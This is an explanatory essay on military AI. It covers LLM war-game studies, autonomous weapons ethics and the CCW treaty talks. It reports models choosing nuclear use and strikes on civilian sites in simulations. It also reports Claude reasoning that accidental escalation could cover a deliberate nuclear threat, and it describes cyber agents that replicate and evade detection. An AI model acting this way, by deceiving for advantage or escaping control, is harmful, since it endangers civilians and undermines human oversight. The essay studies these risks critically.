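| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme action worse. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

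GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but when there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Safety testers who ran only games without deadlines would not have seen the nuclear use.

GPT-5.2's losses give some support to the deterrence argument. Its restraint became predictable and its rivals exploited it, so an adviser that always recommends restraint could invite aggression. But threats did not work well either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. When two copies of Claude played each other, both made credible threats, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

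### Why the results vary

A larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and a nuclear threat 8–22% of the time.

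Part of the difference comes from the counting method. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models faced an opponent, could lose and sometimes had a deadline.

The models' answers can also change when a question is repeated or slightly altered. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't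 Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two officers who ask the same model about the same crisis could therefore get very different advice.

Engineers can also use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to a war game of this kind substantially reduced escalation.

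### Comparison with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, so the models are a poor substitute for a group of people with differing views.

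Payne says this study found that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but its mixed results don't support so strong a claim. Its game had no nuclear option, and the two nuclear studies had no human players, so none of the three shows that models use nuclear weapons more readily than people would in the same game.

### Civilian targets in simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's method to measure legal and moral risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulated air conflicts, in which six countries could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes per game on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian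 or dual-use site, such as a port, averaged 16.5 early in the games and 27.7 late in the games. The death estimates rest on only three past attacks for each kind of target, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

A game allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama's strikes on civilian sites made up less than 1.5% of the maximum. They are still alarming, because the menu labelled these targets as civilian. A real planning tool could leave such options out, but that would not protect a building like the school in Minab, which American records listed as a military site. The benchmark did not test for that kind of mistake.

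Simulations can show that a model will recommend an unlawful or nuclear attack and which conditions make this more likely, but not how likely a deployed system is to contribute to such an attack, because that system will have different instructions and data, and people can reject its advice. A more useful experiment would have officers plan for the same crisis with and without a model, and measure how often its advice changed their decision.

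### Cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers have paid too little attention to military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. A drone that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself, so defenders would have to find every copy. States have a reason to aim such agents at power, water and fuel systems, because threatening these can coerce an enemy. Competition may also push states to release agents before testing them properly.

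When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered agents weakest at the final stage, deciding independently how to achieve the mission. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, so they have probably improved at this stage too.

Critics could object that such an agent would break down when it met something unexpected. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks follow clear rules and are easier to interpret than a battlefield. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. Those programs were only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on ordinary computers, while a capable AI model is far larger and needs powerful chips. Dubber and Lazar accept that running one across scattered machines would be slow and difficult,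 but regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve.

Another objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected quickly. But stealing files once is easier than staying hidden for months. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) adds that a cyber weapon usually works well only until defenders learn of the flaw it uses and fix it. An agent would therefore have to keep finding new flaws.

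Defenders can use agents as well. A NATO research group argued in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) that military networks would not survive a skilled enemy without autonomous software to hunt down hostile programs. This is a good case for agents that stay inside their owner's network. The group also wanted the agents to plan counterattacks, which raises again the risk of machines reacting to each other.

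Deterrence is a weak justification for offensive cyber agents. A state might discourage an enemy from attacking by building an agent that could retaliate even if the state's leaders were killed. But to make the threat believable, the state would have to reveal something about how the agent works, and the enemy could then fix the flaws in its own systems that the agent exploits.

### Nuclear warning and command

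AI could play a part in the earlier steps that a decision to use nuclear weapons depends on. Militaries could use classifiers to look for missile launches in satellite data, and language models to summarise intelligence or compare possible responses. Even if a president personally gives the order, that decision may rest on an error by one of these systems.

Warning software is especially hard to train because there has never been a large nuclear attack to learn from. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A system trained on tests and simulations could also misclassify an unusual event, and its operators might trust it more than Petrov trusted the satellite system.

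AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If software cut the time needed to check a warning from ten minutes to two, a leader would have eight more minutes to think. Better warning would also make a surprise attack harder, which supports deterrence. These benefits depend on governments using the extra minutes to deliberate instead of planning to launch sooner.

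In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some version of this promise. The American and Chinese statement does not cover the warnings and plans that lead up to the decision.

Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese account of their meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control". On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). There appears to be no public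 agreement yet on AI in nuclear warning or planning.

Lonergan points out that the September measures are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no enforcement or verification. They may still matter because other nuclear agreements are failing, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues.

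A government whose drone or cyber agent attacked by mistake could use an incident channel to explain, but the explanation would have to arrive within minutes and the other government would have to believe it. In one of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that its own accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A government that suspected the same trick might ignore an honest explanation.

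## May a machine be left to decide whom to kill?

Some philosophers and lawyers think it would be wrong to let a weapon choose whom to kill even if it wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers would in the same battles. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that if such a choice is inherently wrong for a machine, no level of technical competence can justify it. Anyone who thinks the choice is inherently wrong must be willing to accept some additional deaths to keep the decision with people.

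### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial for this attack. His argument has five steps:

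1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything that a machine will do once it learns from experience.
3. The commander is not to blame for the machine's choice, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
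4. The machine is not to blame, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a machine does wrong, and no person can fairly take the blame.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also cannot deter war crimes if they can never convict anyone. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines already have this flaw.

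As for the fourth step, an army could lock the machine up or destroy it. Sparrow says this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would give us reason for remorse on learning it was innocent. But a machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a human soldier. He compares less developed machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

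Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem to, because he defines "autonomous" more strictly than the Pentagon does. He accepts that the weapons of his time resembled long-range artillery. An officer who fires a shell knows that it may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. A loitering munition that searches for a certain radar signal is more like the shell than like Sparrow's aircraft, but a weapon run by an AI agent that makes its own plans would be more like the aircraft.

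Even then, a commander could be to blame for taking the risk. Suppose tests show that a machine attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 1,000 missions, and a general sends it on 5,000. About five massacres are likely to follow, and she chose to take that risk even though she did not order them. Sparrow objects that it is unfair to punish officers for what they could not control. That would be true if a court convicted her of ordering the massacres, but not if it convicted her of recklessness.

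Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody foresaw the failure. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing. Heyns questions whether they would understand a machine's programming well enough to be criminally liable for what it does. One reply is that officers are at fault if they use a weapon they do not understand.

A state can also accept liability without anyone being guilty of a crime. Heyns suggests assigning responsibility before an army uses the machine, fitting the machine with recorders, and reviewing the footage of every killing. Without state liability, victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so from abroad and would often lack the money. State liability would establish who pays but not who decided that someone should die, and Sparrow thinks the relatives deserve to know that.

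*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the puzzle about who is responsible as incoherent. It argues that a machine is responsible for its decisions if it really makes them, and that otherwise the people who designed and deployed it are responsible.

Even when a person gives the final approval, secrecy and divided work can hide who is responsible, and people may die without anyone answering for it. Commanders approved the strike on the school in Minab, but months later the public still did not know which ones.

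### The dignity argument

Another objection would remain even if a general accepted full responsibility. Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that a machine cannot respect the value of a life or understand what its loss means, so letting it decide to kill degrades human dignity. The premises are that killing someone is permissible only if whoever decides to do it can grasp what killing is, and that no machine can. If both are true, letting a machine decide to kill is wrong even when the law allows the killing, so the objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

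In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey surveys several versions of the argument that these weapons violate human dignity. Some concern the attacker's duty to make a considered judgement before taking a life, and others concern the victim, who cannot appeal to a machine's humanity. A soldier may lower his rifle when he sees a terrified enemy, but a machine will not hold its fire unless its designers built it to.

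The usual reply is that shells and mines understand nothing either. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and the shell cannot show mercy. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow defended a version of the dignity argument that draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must be aimed at them as persons. A response to him, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

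Defenders of the argument can answer that a human gunner decided to kill whoever was in the trench. But an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy every tank in a valley has made much the same decision. Heyns accepts the comparison with mines, and says the lack of a human decision was one reason for banning them. His position is consistent, but he would also have to explain why armies may fire artillery at soldiers they cannot see.

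The dignity argument is more convincing when software picks out individuals, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The officer who launches the weapon does not choose among those people, so nobody considers whether the person the software selects should be killed and the others spared.

Sharkey also discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks that civilians' dignity is more at risk than soldiers', because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. (Most conscripts cannot.) Living in constant fear of unpredictable weapons could violate civilians' dignity, much as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same fear. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, so campaigners should not rely on this argument alone. Saxton writes in Lawfare that the main danger comes from the people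 who use the weapons, because autonomy may make them feel more distant from the killing.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) that many weapons will probably have both a remote-controlled and an autonomous mode, and that outsiders will not know which one the operator used. They could then say only that a death may have violated someone's dignity. Baker admits that a secret violation is still a violation, so this is more a problem for enforcing a ban than for the moral claim. His further claim that the laws of war focus almost exclusively on physical harm understates the place of dignity in those laws, because the Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against captured and wounded people.

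### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has partly funded, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gives six reasons. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a person, and can combine information from more sources before it shoots. It feels no fear or anger. People under stress tend to ignore facts that contradict their expectations, which he thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner, and a machine need not share this habit. A machine working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some of them.

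Arkin supports his case with a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Some 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. These answers show that people often fall short of the law, but they do not show that a machine would do better. Most of the questions also concerned attitudes or lesser abuses, not unlawful killings.

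Removing anger would not prevent crimes that leaders order in cold blood. Arkin's own list of why people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and military usefulness. A soldier may refuse to shoot a row of prisoners, but a machine controlled by the officer who wants them dead may be unable to refuse. Heyns argues that soldiers can be cruel but can also show more compassion than the law demands. Arkin's machine would need a reliable way to refuse unlawful orders, and armies may not want to buy a machine with that ability.

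Critics also doubt that software can judge proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with their military advantage. According to the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose work Amanda Sharkey summarises, software could handle the easy part of the problem, such as choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard part is deciding whether the target justifies any attack near a school.

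The military advantage of an attack depends on more than a weapon's sensors can detect. Destroying a bridge may stop an enemy advance in the morning but achieve nothing in the afternoon, after the enemy has crossed. An attacker must also consider whether the advance could be stopped another way, whether a better opportunity will come, and how the enemy will respond. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow doubts that any computer could make such judgements without human-level general intelligence.

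Arkin can reply that a commander could make the hard judgement before launch and send the machine only where few civilians are likely to be. Sparrow concedes that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people when used in a limited area against submarines, aircraft or tanks. The machines would still have trouble recognising a wounded soldier or a warship too badly damaged to fight.

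Sparrow also rejects "better than soldiers" as the standard, arguing that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters is not excused because others kill three. That is true of the soldier, but a commander who must send either soldiers or machines, and expects both to make mistakes despite every precaution, has a strong reason to choose whichever will kill fewer civilians. If that is the machine, civilians in the area might well prefer it too. Sparrow calls such consent coerced because the attacker makes them choose between two threats, but their preference is still evidence of how much the lower risk matters to them.

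Armies could get some of the benefits Arkin describes without giving the machine the final decision to kill. If software recognises civilians better than soldiers do, it could block a soldier's shot instead of firing its own. This would not work for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, or when a person cannot respond in time.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes his prototype, tested only in simulation, as "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. But he thinks there might be a moral duty to use such machines if they came to comply with the law better than people do.

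### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much human judgement an attack must involve. The phrase came out of the political debate over autonomous weapons, and many people who used it could not say what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

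The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour changes if those reasons or facts change. The philosophers give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognises enemy tanks by the weather in its training pictures has the same fault, even if it has not yet made a mistake.

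The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The decision that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

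On this account, having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. A weapon under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon's behavior depends on her reasons, and she is clearly to blame.

A drone may lock on to a truck that its pilot has chosen and then lose contact with her. The software follows the truck's image, so it carries out the pilot's decision as long as nothing important changes. If a child walks up to the truck or the soldiers in it surrender, the pilot has a reason to stop the attack, but the drone does not respond to that reason. The tracking condition is therefore much easier to meet on an empty road than in a market street. The tracing condition is easier to establish, since the pilot meets it if her training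 has taught her how often the lock fails and that she may be unable to call off the attack.

A system that ranks targets can fail the tracking condition even if an officer approves every strike, though that approval seems to give people more control. Suppose a military building on the list has become a school and the database still has the old entry. The ranking stays the same, so the system fails the condition unless the officer or someone else checks the building. It may also fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a system's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Minab may have been such a case, since some staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch old records and its maker did not accept that task.

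A drone that nobody can call back may therefore be under better control than a target list on which an officer approves every line. This usefully corrects the idea that a final click is enough to ensure human control. But the two conditions do not specify how reliably a system must respond, or whose reasons count when people disagree. They also allow a weapon to choose its own targets in suitable circumstances, which someone who accepts the dignity argument would reject.

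### What this means for engineers

Sparrow's argument excuses careful programmers from blame for a particular massacre, but not for knowingly building a weapon when nobody will be responsible for what it does. Engineers who accept his first step should ask, before they start, which officer will be responsible for the weapon, and make sure its logs record who launched it and with what settings.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must enable users to check whether a system will let them act as they should. A warning on page 300 of a manual does not do this for an officer who has 30 seconds per target. The targeting screen could instead list the checks the software has not made. Engineers could also test whether officers can predict the system's mistakes after training.

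Engineers can do less to answer the dignity argument, since a more accurate weapon would still not understand what it was doing. An engineer who accepts the argument should refuse to build weapons that choose people to kill, but could work on a gun that shoots down missiles. If Arkin is right, refusing may also do harm, because better machines could save civilians. But he includes scientists and industrialists among those who should answer for violations of the law.

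### What the public thinks

In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61% of people across 28 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey. Many opponents shared the two main philosophical objections: 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

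Opinions also depend on the circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, reports an experiment on Americans' worries about accidents, responsibility and dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The experiment found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. Public opposition may therefore shrink if the weapons become more accurate, although that would not answer the dignity argument.

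## Treaty, existing law or national rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still disagree about whether to write new law for them. Many want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. Russia says the laws of war already cover them, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. Engineers work mostly under national rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and under limits some suppliers write into their contracts.

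### The case for a treaty

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and a ban on those that target people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles, but with limits on what they attack and on how long and how widely they search.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of an autonomous weapon probably will not know what it will hit, or when and where. How much they know depends on how they use it. If a loitering munition searches one square kilometre of desert for five minutes, its user has a fair idea of what it may find. The user knows much less if it searches 1,000 square kilometres for a day, because villagers may cross the area at any hour. Existing law requires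 precautions in both cases but sets no maximum area or time. A treaty could set these limits, or at least require every state to set its own.

*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, renews the organisation's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One reason for treating people differently from objects is that a person's legal protection can change in seconds. It becomes unlawful to attack a soldier who surrenders, while a tank almost always remains a military objective. Critics can object that a tank has people in it, so the ban would let a machine kill the crew but not the infantry walking beside them. The ban would also deny a useful weapon to a country short of soldiers and facing an infantry assault. Better classifiers would weaken the argument that these weapons could attack the wrong people,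 but not the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity.

In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from a text drafted by government experts. By November it counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Being open to an agreement is a weaker commitment than being ready to negotiate one, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth in support.

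### The case for existing law

Russia argued in November that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, Jurist reports. Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The case for relying on existing law is stronger than many campaigners acknowledge. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid commanders from using a drone in a town if the drone cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A new treaty would need to define the weapons it covers, and a badly drafted definition could outlaw the guns that protect ships or lead armies to return to cruder weapons. Governments that already bomb cities unlawfully might also ignore the treaty, in which case it would mainly restrain their opponents.

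The last point would count against every law of war, including the ban on poison gas, but most states obey that ban. A better reply is that existing law permits some weapons that treaty supporters want to forbid. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle in an evacuated area might satisfy all three rules if it could recognise surrender and injury. Treaty supporters want to change the law, so showing that current law covers the drone does not answer them.

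Israel has also told CCW meetings that existing law is sufficient and that governments should keep an open mind about the benefits of such weapons. It accepts that human judgement is necessary but says people apply it throughout a weapon's development and when deciding to use it, which would mean that nobody has to approve each attack.

China's position sounds closer to the treaty supporters', but the ban it describes may add very little to existing law. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five features of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, an off switch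 would be enough to make it acceptable, and the ban would cover only indiscriminate weapons, which are already illegal.

### The case for voluntary standards

At the November conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Governments can agree on such norms quickly and revise them when the software changes, while amending a treaty can take years. Voluntary norms can also cover planning and targeting software, which a weapons treaty would probably leave out. Armed forces that share test methods or report accidents to one another may prevent some deaths without having to agree on what "autonomous" means. If most of them follow a practice, it can later become binding law.

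A government can drop a voluntary norm whenever the norm becomes inconvenient, which is most likely in a war. Voluntary norms also depend on the largest military powers continuing to take part, and recently those powers have not.

### How one country can block the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its members have adopted five protocols so far, each covering a particular kind of weapon or hazard and binding only the states that accept it. The fourth, from 1995, shows that members can act early, because it banned lasers designed to blind people when no army had yet used them widely.

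Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal or a decision on procedure. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so members had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

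An advantage of consensus is that an agreement accepted by Russia, China and the United States would restrain the armies most able to build these weapons, while one they reject may not. But states do not need a veto to avoid unwelcome obligations, because they can decline to join a protocol. A treaty can still put pressure on states that do not join, which is one reason to block it. For example, allies may refuse to host a banned weapon, and suppliers in member states may stop selling parts for it.

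### The September report

The CCW held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group's task was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

In August 2026 the draft looked promising. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed it as a record of where members' views had converged. But an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that no part had consensus until the whole text did, so any member could reopen an agreed passage in the last week.

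On the final day, 4 September, American and Russian opposition still put the outcome in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The experts then adopted a report by consensus. *New global accord close to being finalised*, a brief item by World Radio Switzerland, says that the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it failed to deal with weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it during the week.

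The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country chaired the talks, called the report an important step (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Agreement among 128 states on a common text was progress, but it was possible partly because the text committed them to nothing and because a phrase like "meaningful human control" can mean a person approving each shot or a general approving a weapon months earlier.

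### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (see also Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

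Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes to the text through the week.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
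| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates told one another that Russia's negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his view of the outcome is partisan, but other reports agree about the result. According to Jurist, the official text is a draft final document, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1. The document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and postpones deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

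A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts have to write an instrument of unspecified type, and their mandate no longer mentions prohibitions or restrictions.

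Compared with earlier mandates, the new one still goes a little further.

| Agreed in | Task given to the experts |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2021 wording comes from a United Nations (2022) report and the 2023 wording from United Nations (2025) records. Members took five years to move from discussing measures to drafting a document. At that pace, a treaty in 2028 seems unlikely, and any member can still block one at the end.

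The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026 but will leave office at the end of the year without one.

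### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. It passed a resolution on autonomous weapons three years in a row.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

China and Israel abstained in 2023. In 2025 China abstained again and Israel voted against. The resolutions are not binding and called only for reports and consultations. A state could vote for them without wanting a ban, as the United States did twice, so the votes are a poor measure of how many governments would sign a treaty.

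The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty is a good precedent for bypassing a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. But that text was finished and most arms exporters supported it, whereas autonomous weapons have no finished treaty text and two of the main military powers oppose even starting on one.

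### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a ban often cite landmines. In May 1996 the states in the CCW agreed only to weak new limits on them. Five months later Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and they finished it in September 1997. More than 160 states joined and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Governments reached a treaty on cluster munitions by a similar route in 2008.

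When the CCW's 2021 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, said the situation resembled the one that had produced those two treaties. Several regional conferences followed, but no government did what Canada had done. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it because they fear a Russian attack. Autonomous drones are likely to be harder to give up than mines, since an army can use them in attack as well as defence and they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Ukraine and its neighbours would take a serious risk if they renounced these drones and Russia did not.

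A treaty among willing states could still affect engineers. If it followed the landmine treaty, it would forbid members from helping anyone develop a banned weapon, so a company in Austria or Brazil could not make targeting software for such a weapon for a foreign customer. It would do little to stop an American company from hiring the same engineers to work in California.

### Summits and the Political Declaration

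The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported its call for responsible use. Israel attended but did not sign. The ICRC saw the summit as evidence of interest in political action. A similar number of governments, but not China, supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

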